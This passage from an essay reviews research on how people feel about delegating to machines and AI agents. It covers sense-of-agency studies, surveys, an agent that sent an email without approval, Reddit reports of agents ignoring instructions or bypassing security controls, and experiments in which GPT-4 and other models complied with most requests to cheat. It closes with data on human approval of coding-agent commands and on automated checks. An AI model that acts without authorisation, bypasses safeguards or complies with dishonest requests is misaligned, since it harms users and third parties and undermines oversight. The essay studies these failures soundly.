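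Weak binding may be an especially poor guide to what people feel when they delegate to software. In an experiment by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall that Didion and colleagues describe, two people sharing a key both showed binding, although only the one who started the press said that they had caused the tone. When the partner was a computer, people did not show the same binding but still claimed agency when told that they had caused the tone. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding tracked people's sense of agency when they worked with another person but not with a computer.

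Buehner and Humphreys' basic point seems right, since binding clearly depends in part on seeing one event as the cause of another. Wiesing and Zimmermann give good reason to think that intention adds to binding, but not that researchers can use a few dozen milliseconds of it to measure how much control someone feels. The aircraft experiment is harder to explain by causal belief alone, because pressing the button caused the manoeuvre whether the volunteer or the computer had chosen the heading. Causal belief could explain the result only if people see their press as a weaker cause when a computer has made the decision. They may well do so, but then causal belief is close to what most people mean by feeling in control.

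### What this means for the person who sets the goal

If binding measures the feeling of agency, the experiments count against the claim that setting a goal feels like control. In the pointing task, people showed less binding when the computer gave more help, even though they still chose the target. When they chose where the game character went, they showed no more binding than when the computer chose at random.

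The ratings support the claim more strongly. In Didion and colleagues' game, people who had chosen the direction judged that they had caused the movement, even though the computer had carried it out. Similarly, the woman who tells the car to take her to her hospital appointment might not feel that she is making it turn, but if someone asks her afterwards who caused the trip, she can sensibly say that she did.

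The ratings in the aircraft task are consistent with this, even though they fell while the goal stayed the same. The researchers had set the goal of avoiding the other aircraft, while the volunteers chose the heading. Their ratings fell when the computer took over that choice. In both experiments, people took more credit for an outcome when they had selected it than when they had only triggered it. Ratings were also slightly higher when the volunteers entered the heading than when they only engaged it, so choosing was not the only factor.

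The wording of the questions matters as well. Both teams asked people whether they had caused a movement, not whether they had been in control. A person can cause something without controlling it, as when she accidentally knocks over a glass. Berberian and colleagues also asked only about the manoeuvre, and volunteers might have claimed more control if asked about keeping the aircraft safe. Similarly, a taxi passenger might say that she controls where the taxi goes but not how it changes lanes.

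The claim is therefore more plausible for considered judgement than for immediate feeling, and only when the person has chosen the outcome rather than working towards someone else's goal. Even this conclusion depends heavily on one online game, because Coyle and colleagues collected no ratings of control and Pfister and colleagues measured only binding.

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add "friction" so that people stop and consider their responsibility before giving a computer an instruction. This could help someone who can still change the instruction. If she can't, it may only make her feel responsible for something she has no power to prevent.

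### From two seconds to several hours

The longest delay in these experiments was 2.25 seconds, and binding was inconsistent even at these short delays. Automation had no significant effect in the aircraft task at 750 milliseconds, but help with pointing had an effect at delays of 700 milliseconds or less. In Zanatto and colleagues' study, people who acted on an alert showed binding only at delays longer than 1.75 seconds, and only when they had little to remember. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the window of time in which binding occurs varies by task. Nobody can predict from these results what a person would feel about a program that an AI agent finishes three hours after she asks for it.

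The experiments may also underestimate how much a goal contributes to felt control over a longer task, because their trials are short. On Pacherie's account, people compare results with their intentions at several levels, the highest of which concerns progress towards the goal. In a two-second trial, almost everything a person can notice happens at the execution level. On a forty-minute drive, a person can also see that she is on the right road, that she is on time and that the car has stopped doing whatever worried her at the start.

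These tests could also overestimate how long felt control lasts. A volunteer in the aircraft task had to attend to a new problem every few seconds, while the supervisor of a reliable machine may have nothing to do for an hour. The supervisor's attention will probably wander, as the pilots' did in Casner and colleagues' simulator.

The results apply most directly to individual moments within a long task, such as approving one lane change or pressing a button to accept a suggested route. People will probably feel less in control at those moments if the machine has already made the choice, even when they can still refuse it. The results don't show whether those moments add up to a feeling about the whole journey. Wener and Evans' rail commuters made none of the driving decisions but reported about as much control as the drivers did.

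A better test would last an hour or more and give people a goal they cared about. Researchers could let half the participants choose the goal and assign it to the rest. Within each half, some people would make the detailed choices themselves, while a machine would make them for the others. Researchers could ask how much control people felt over the details and over the result, and build in a fault to see who noticed and corrected it. This would separate the effect of choosing a goal from that of working towards it, and show whether the people who felt most in control were also the ones who could stop the machine.

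## Which choices people want to keep

Binding and ratings measure what people feel after a machine has acted, but not which choices they would refuse to hand over. The woman with the hospital appointment might let an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending messages, find a free slot and book it. She might still want to approve the message telling her employer she will be away, and to tell her sister about a diagnosis herself.

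People keep choices for at least three reasons. A woman whose agent can write and send her messages may still write to her employer herself because she knows her employer, the agent doesn't, and she expects a better outcome. She may also feel responsible for the message because it goes out under her name. And she may think that telling her sister the news is worth doing herself, however well a machine could do it. If she is worried about the outcome, a more capable agent should change her mind. If she is worried about responsibility, it may be enough to read the message before the agent sends it. Neither would persuade her to let the agent tell her sister.

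### Putting a price on the right to decide

Economists have usually treated the right to decide as a means of getting what one wants. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also value it for its own sake. In their game, a "principal" could keep control of a project or delegate it to another player, the "agent". Whoever had control picked an effort level and one of two versions of the project, and the two players could prefer different versions. The effort level set the project's chance of success, so an effort of 60 gave it a 60% chance, and higher levels cost more.

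A principal might refuse to delegate because she expected the agent to make little effort or disliked risk. To rule out these explanations, Bartling and colleagues asked each principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. If the agent had chosen less, she kept control. A principal who set the minimum at 60 indicated that she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating to an agent who chose exactly 60. Her answer did not depend on what she expected the agent to do.

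At that point, keeping control and delegating each amounted to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Later, the principals put cash values on the same lotteries without any mention of the game. Suppose that one of them valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 and the lottery from delegating at 117. She had treated the two as equal in the game, so control itself must have been worth 17 to her:

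100 + value of control = 117

On average, people valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, so most were giving up something of value to stay in charge.

Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation because success depended on a number, not on skill. Distrust of the agent doesn't fit well either, because people paid more for control when the agent's interests were closer to their own. They also paid more when the stakes were higher. Mistakes are harder to rule out. Random slips cannot account for the premium, because it appeared with ten different sets of payoffs and people who paid more in one game tended to pay more in others. But someone who habitually set a cautious minimum could produce the same pattern without caring about control.

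The game also doesn't show which part of control people paid to keep. A principal who delegated gave up the choice of project version, which resembles choosing a goal, and the choice of effort, which is closer to execution. She might have paid just as much to keep only the choice of version.

Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot dealt with overconfidence differently in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017). Their volunteers could make choices that won or lost them money, or delegate those choices. Ability mattered, so people might have refused to delegate because they overrated themselves. The researchers therefore asked people how good they thought they were and used the answers to help work out whether they should have delegated. People still kept the choice too often, whether they stood to gain or to lose. They also seemed to know that this was costing them money,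 so simple miscalculation is a less likely explanation.

Both experiments suggest that some people will refuse to delegate to a machine that is only slightly better than they are. They don't show how much better it would have to be outside the laboratory, where people also care about status and blame. For example, Bartling and colleagues mention the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, whose planned merger collapsed in 1998 because their executives disagreed over who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. The executives may have valued control itself, but they may also have wanted the more prestigious jobs.

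### An algorithm people can adjust

People may not need to make a whole decision themselves to feel that they have a say in it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised maths test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

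Only about a third of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, and a similar share did when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

A second study varied how much people could adjust a model's forecasts. Just under half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with roughly 70% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 or even 2 points. A 2-point change is about a ninth of the model's average error, so it could not have corrected most of the mistakes people were worried about. If people had wanted control mainly to improve the forecasts, many more of them should have chosen the model when the limit was larger.

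In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not. But those who could change them by at most 10 points were about as satisfied as those who could make any change they liked.

In these studies, a little control helped people because it persuaded them to use a model that forecast better than they did. But a company could use the same method to persuade people to accept a bad model. People who can adjust a forecast by 2 points have some control, unlike the panic patients whose dial did nothing, but probably much less than their willingness to use the model suggests.

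The task also gave people little reason to feel responsible. They were forecasting strangers' scores, and the worst that could happen was a smaller bonus. A doctor who could adjust an algorithm's estimate only slightly might be much less satisfied, because she would be responsible for the treatment that followed.

### What people say they would delegate

AI agents can take on much more varied work than forecasting. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about everyday tasks that an agent might do. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person saw one from each area. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

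| Area | Average amount people wanted AI to do |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People usually chose something in between "none" and "the entire amount". They chose "none" in 16% of their answers and "the entire amount" in 15%. In mental health, however, 32% of answers were "none".

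Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. This fits the idea that people keep choices because they expect to do better themselves, although someone who likes the idea of an agent may rate both trust and delegation highly.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people would be that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. More worried people wanted to delegate less, but only by 0.08 points for each step on the worry scale. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" would predict a drop of about 0.3 points, which is less than the difference predicted by a single point of trust. The worth of doing something oneself therefore seems to matter only a little for the average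 task in this survey. It could matter a great deal for a few tasks, such as writing a story or consoling a friend, but the researchers did not test whether its effect varied between areas.

After the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors, people did not want to delegate less just because a task affected their own well-being or identity. So we can't assume that people keep every choice that matters to them personally. Someone may want a reliable machine to track their medication doses because they care deeply about getting them right. People may also trust agents less with personal matters, in which case adjusting for trust would hide part of the effect.

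In written answers, people often wanted to hand over the work but keep a decision. One person wanted an agent to coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". For emotional distress, 92% of the usable answers asked the AI to help or advise, and one person wanted "a sounding board". Wheeler and colleagues call the general pattern *bounded autonomy*, in which the agent does much of the work while people keep authority over the decisions that matter.

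The survey doesn't show that most respondents wanted a veto over the AI. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval, an override or the final say. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so many people may have wanted a veto without mentioning it. People who wanted no AI involvement weren't asked this question, so their reasons are missing from the written answers.

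The people in the survey all had experience with AI, and 62% viewed it positively, so other Americans may want to delegate less. They were also imagining agents that might work perfectly. Some answers to hypothetical questions were plainly not serious. When asked what they would pay for a one-off automated service, people gave a median of $10 and a maximum of $200,000. The comparison between areas is more reliable because each person rated all nine, so any general enthusiasm or dislike affected them all. Rankings of individual tasks would be much less reliable, since fewer than 60 people on average saw each scenario.

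### An email nobody had approved

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched what happened when people used a real agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated it from 1 to 5:

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
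|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out because OpenClaw sent it without showing the students a draft, and all 20 objected to the lack of a confirmation step. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it *delegation regret* when people are unhappy that the agent acted without their authorisation, even if they are satisfied with what it produced.

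One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it, partly because the student might have wanted to add or remove something. In Didion and colleagues' game, giving a specific instruction was enough for people to judge that they had caused the outcome. This student had given such an instruction but wanted to make a second decision before the outcome became final.

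Responsibility probably mattered too, because a professor would judge the student, not OpenClaw, for a badly worded email. Another student found it "scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". But the study did not measure responsibility separately, so students could have wanted to approve emails only to make them better.

High stakes alone did not make students want to approve what the agent did. Students could lose a grade by submitting the wrong file, yet the submission check was the task they least wanted to approve. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email was different because it was both irreversible and visible to someone else. But in the submission check, the agent only recommended a file, so students could check its answer before submitting. Comparing the two tasks mainly shows that people care whether an agent advises or acts.

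Researchers would need to test irreversibility and visibility separately to tell their effects apart. For example, an agent could permanently delete a private file or post a public message that the student could edit later. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. They also gave everyone the tasks in the same order, so the email may have stood out partly because it was the agent's first action that students could not undo. Students also rated the email task the least successful, which could explain some of the drop in trust.

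The students' wish to approve the email was significantly stronger than for any other task, even after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is probably not an accident of the small sample. But the study included only 20 computer science students and one agent, so it cannot show how common the feeling is. The students might have felt no regret if the agent had shown them a draft.

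This is compatible with Wheeler and colleagues' survey, in which people were happier to delegate communication than almost anything else. The communication tasks in that survey included translating, summarising conversations and drafting messages, which need not commit anyone to anything. People can want an agent to do nearly all the work on an email and still want to decide whether to send it. Asking people how much of a task they would delegate will not reveal this preference, because pressing "send" is a tiny part of the work.

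Small actions can also upset people when they are unexpected. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file to their folder without telling them. The file was harmless and easy to delete, so difficulty undoing the action cannot explain their reaction. Telling them about the file might have been enough, without asking for their approval.

### Choices people don't notice they have lost

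People can insist on keeping a choice only if they know an agent is about to make it, or find out in time to reverse it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did delegated work in ways users had not wanted. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described such failures. They sorted the failures into 23 types, including ignoring an instruction, departing from an approved plan, and taking a consequential step without asking.

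Users complained 276 times that an agent failed to ask before a consequential step, and 81 times that an agent asked unnecessarily. People are more likely to write about a deleted file than about a needless question, so these counts don't show that the first problem is three times as common. Still, people seem to object to both, so an agent that asked about everything would not give them what they want.

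Mittal and colleagues then recruited 73 experienced users, who each rated five types of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. On a seriousness scale from 1 to 5, they rated needless requests for permission at 1.93, among the lowest scores, and bypassing security controls at 4.24, the highest. The types they considered more serious tended to be those they considered harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61).

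Relying on users to say which choices they want to keep can miss important ones. Users may ask for control over the actions they can see, such as sending an email, and overlook less visible ones they would care about more, such as disabling a security check. Users who want to approve every important action still have no control over an action that the agent never reports.

People's memories are not a good guide either. The researchers asked the 73 users to describe a time when an agent had failed them, before showing them any examples. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. Asking people what has gone wrong without giving examples will therefore miss many of the choices they would have wanted to make.

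Users who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again. Perhaps failures turn out to be less bad than people imagine, or users learn to deal with them. But people who had a terrible experience may have stopped using agents, and the researchers recruited only current users. Nearly half of the participants were software engineers, and an agent's changes to code are often easier to undo than a sent message.

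Experience also affected how people proposed to prevent a repeat. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had lived through one more often suggested clearer instructions or more checking. Instructions are easier to change and leave the agent free to do useful work, but they give people less actual control than a permission that blocks an action, because an agent can ignore them. Ignored instructions were the second most common complaint in the Reddit posts.

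## Dishonesty when people give a machine a goal instead of rules

An agent can do something its user wants but would rather not ask for. Suppose the woman who needs a hospital appointment tells her agent to get the earliest slot it can, and it gets one by exaggerating her symptoms. She did not ask it to lie, and she may prefer not to know that it did.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of being able to give a machine a goal instead of rules. In 13 experiments, participants had a small reason to cheat, and the researchers varied how they could hand the job to a machine or another person.

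### Ten rolls of a die

In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating on it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

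Each participant reported die rolls in only one of four ways. Participants who reported the rolls themselves had to see a roll, such as a 1, and enter a higher number to cheat. Those who wrote rules for a program stated what it should report for each of the six possible rolls, so to cheat as much as possible they had to write "6" six times.

A person training a program picks one of three sets of example reports of die rolls. The reports always match the rolls in one set, are sometimes higher in another, and are always 6 in the third. Each set shows ten rolls but only five reports, so the person is slightly unsure what the program will learn.

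When he sets a goal, he turns a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Each position has a target total between 35 and 60 that he doesn't see, and the program changes rolls at random until it reaches that total.

Study 1 had 597 participants, and those in the machine groups had to delegate. Study 2 had 801, who could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the table includes only them and the people who had no machine. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance differences in who took part.

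| Who reported the rolls | People (Study 1, Study 2) | Honest | Range in Study 1 | Range in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152, 205 | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program following the participant's rules | 142, 104 | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program trained on chosen examples | 150, 103 | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program given a goal | 153, 99 | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

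Köbis and colleagues explain these differences by noting that most people dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as liars. Someone who writes a rule that turns a 1 into a 6 has written down a lie, while the dial gets him the same money without his having to state it. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, speaks of a "convenient moral distance" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that people use the ambiguity of a goal or a training set to justify misconduct.

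This explanation doesn't cover the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. These people had to spell out the lie and were still less honest than those who reported for themselves. Handing over the job may itself make cheating easier. It may also be easier to write a dishonest rule once than to enter a false number several times.

### Did people mean to cheat?

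The 15% figure is less striking than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and about 14% of people would have landed on it by turning the dial at random. With the three training sets, about 50% of people were honest, whereas random choice would have made 33% honest. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, but random choices on the dial would raise those numbers too.

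In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of dial to 788 people. With the original labels, 31% chose maximum profit and 11% chose full accuracy. Random choices would have put about 14% at each end, so this is evidence that people were not choosing at random and that many wanted the extra money. But about a fifth chose the midpoint, which could mean a deliberate compromise or a lack of interest.

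This follow-up also found low honesty among people using the dial, but it was not an independent replication because two of its researchers had worked on the original study. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that the original methods could not show why honesty fell, because writing six rules and turning a dial differ in effort and wording as well as in how openly a person has to cheat. They therefore used the dial for everyone and changed only two things about it.

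Half of the participants could preview what the program would report for ten sample rolls at each position on the seven-point dial. They used the preview, trying 7.5 positions on average, compared with 2.8 among people without it. But knowing more about the program did not make them more honest. Their average setting was 4.28, against 4.09 without the preview, a difference that was not statistically significant.

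People who had seen the preview asked for about as much cheating as people who hadn't, which counts against the idea that people cheat because they don't know what the machine will do. Köbis and colleagues had also checked what a separate group expected from each of the three training sets, and the most common expectation for each was accurate.

The other change was to label the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". With these labels, the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%. Köbis and colleagues had earlier found that their result held with new labels, but those labels ranged from not prioritising profit at all to fully prioritising it, so they didn't mention cheating either.

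Wording therefore explains much of the effect. Even so, 70% of people asked for some false reporting when the dial had "cheating" written on it. In the original studies, only about a quarter of people cheated when they wrote rules, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

Engelmann and colleagues' result can be interpreted in two ways. The "maximize profit" setting may let people do something they know is wrong without having to call it wrong. Or it may persuade them that the act isn't wrong, since an experimenter who offers the setting in a paid study seems to permit its use. People who believe this aren't evading responsibility, because they don't think they did anything wrong. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that vague goals produce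 more cheating, but much weaker evidence that people choose them to protect their consciences.

The most anyone could gain was 25 cents in every group, so low stakes cannot explain the differences between the methods. They do limit how far the result applies. Someone who would take 25 cents from a research budget might not lie on a tax return, where lying could harm others and bring a penalty. But a larger sum might tempt more people.

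### Asking in ordinary words

People usually instruct AI agents in writing rather than with a dial. In a third study, 390 participants reported the rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot. Participants said they intended about 25% of the instructions as requests to cheat, while independent raters judged 40% to be such requests. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

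By either count, people asked for much less cheating than they did with the dial. The proposed mechanism does not easily explain this, because people can easily hint in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues had listed it among the methods that let people be vague. Perhaps people are less tempted by a blank box than by a dial that offers profit as a ready-made choice. The 25% to 40% range is probably a better guide than 85% to cheating by people who type requests to an AI agent.

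The bigger difference was in how the instructions were carried out. Köbis and colleagues gave them to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer had intended. A fourth study, in which 695 people gave instructions and 869 others carried them out, used a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

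The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives these rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Report die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declare income | 26% | 61% |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In the tax game, people also intended the machine to cheat slightly more than the human agent. On average, they meant the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. Nobody in the tax game used a goal dial, so the game doesn't show whether the dial would produce as much cheating when a charity loses money.

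Köbis and colleagues also tested a later sample of GPT-4's answers and three other models on the die rolls. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to models in use in 2026.

The refusals show that a human delegate can supply a limit that the instructions left out. The employer in Joshua Greene's example does not need to tell an employee not to break the law, partly because the employee may refuse to break it. A person who delegates to a compliant machine loses that safeguard unless somebody builds the limit into the machine.

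Köbis and colleagues tested six ways to stop AI models from misreporting die rolls. They wrote three messages and placed each either in the company's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop the three models other than GPT-4 from misreporting rolls. The most effective method was to add to the user's request that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

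The researchers note that someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence banning a specific lie himself. A company could add it for him, but only if it had foreseen that lie. Such a ban is hard to write in advance because even the person who leaves the means open may not have thought of the lie.

### Will more delegation mean more dishonesty?

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people use more artificial delegates, and calls for ways to curb it both in an agent's design and while the agent is running. The review cites Köbis and colleagues as showing that people prefer agents to cheat covertly when the dishonesty is implicit in their design. This slightly overstates the findings, because when participants in Study 2 could choose whether to delegate, they were no more likely to do so with the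 dial than with explicit rules, although the researchers had predicted they would be. After the studies with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

People can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest delegate. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a similar pattern with human agents in an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues, where people deciding how much to give away tended to choose the agents who would give the least.

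As its title indicates, that paper found that delegating to artificial agents can make people behave more cooperatively in a group task. So delegation does not always make people behave worse, and its effect probably depends on what the task rewards and what the interface offers. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which moral AI delegates increase cooperation at first but eventually make cooperative people rarer, which reduces demand for the delegates. In that model, delegation changes which kinds of people do well, not anyone's conscience, so the process differs from the one Köbis and colleagues propose.

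What a person gains by delegating also depends on how others treat them for it. In the experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could do a task themselves or delegate it, and their reward then depended on how others judged them. After a bad outcome, those who had delegated to a machine received 12.96 units of experimental money on average, compared with 8.53 for those who had caused it themselves. But they also received more after a good outcome, 27.00 compared with 23.78, so the effect may not be specific to blame. Rewards varied widely, and only 73 people had the chance to use a machine.

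### Choosing the goal without owning the means

In the die task, nobody could earn more than 35 cents without a false report. A participant who turned the dial towards profit had already chosen to lie and roughly how much. The program decided only which rolls to change, which hardly matters morally. The participant had plenty of actual control over the result, but the dial let him avoid saying what he was doing.

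Goals outside the laboratory usually leave more choices to the machine. The woman's agent could look for a cancelled appointment, or it could exaggerate her symptoms. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of an Airbnb host who would never gather the neighbours to fix prices but might use a pricing program that has the same effect. The host chose only the goal of earning more, and the program's choices decide whether other people are treated fairly. People in Didion and colleagues' game mostly denied causing an outcome after giving a general instruction. The host could easily deny causing the price-fixing too, and might even believe it.

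Goal-only instructions make intent hard to prove. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan says that a record of someone asking an AI system to "maximize my profit" does not show whether the person meant it innocently. Nils Köbis, in the same interview, calls for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. Such limits would probably prevent some cheating, but they would also make delegation less useful, since honest people often set a goal because they don't know the best way to reach it.

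A narrower remedy would let people set goals but require the agent to ask before it misleads anyone. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the question would matter more than the amount of technical detail. The woman might readily approve a form headed "optimised symptom summary", but hesitate if the agent asked whether to tell the hospital that she is in more pain than she is.

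## Programmers who approve plans but not each command

Requiring an agent to ask first protects people only if they read the question. Coding agents can ask programmers for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Some of the most detailed records of how programmers respond come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code users often send back a plan but hardly ever refuse a command.

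### From the request to the finished change

Suppose a programmer who looks after the hospital's booking website gives a coding agent the goal of letting patients cancel appointments online. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan to add a cancel button, mark the appointment as cancelled in the database, email the patient and write tests. The programmer replies that the site should also offer the free slot to the waiting list, and the agent revises the plan.

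At the execution level, the agent edits files and runs *shell commands*, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each prompt shows the programmer one action, such as installing a package, and he allows or refuses it. When the agent has finished, he reads a *diff*, which lists the lines it added and removed, and decides whether to keep the change.

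This last review gives him full control over the code, because he can throw it away, but it comes too late to stop anything the agent did along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the finished code. If the agent tested the cancellation email by sending it to every real patient, the diff might not show it.

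Experienced programmers seem to put most of their effort into the plan and the finished code change. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The programmers drafted plans with the agent, broke the work into small pieces and checked the results, but rarely watched the agent work. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. The researchers suspect that the programmers didn't need to watch because the agent finished each small task quickly. Programmers who leave an agent running for hours may have more reason to watch.

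### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code session records to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

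Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so he has less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that new users approved each action partly because the original settings required it. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

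The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users did not intervene much more often. They interrupted one turn in eleven. But half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so that is fairly frequent for someone who works with an agent all day.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons:

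| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User | To supply missing technical information or a correction | 32% |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | The agent had already helped enough | 7% |
| User | To take the next step personally | 7% |
| User | To change the requirements | 5% |
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
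| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Agent | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The agent most often stopped to ask about the plan. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons users interrupted it, although some of their corrections may have prevented one. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed 203 users of various coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

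Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. This makes supervision easier, but part of the programmer's control then depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure, and it won't stop to ask about a mistake it makes confidently.

### Three per cent of commands, 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

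Anthropic takes the 3% rejection rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. A low rejection rate can't show this by itself, because most commands are harmless. Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 commands, 10 of which would do damage, and refuses 30, or 3%. He may have refused all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless but unnecessary ones, or he may have refused 30 harmless commands and approved all 10 dangerous ones.

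To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, which reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

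The figures Anthropic gives for the overlap are enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

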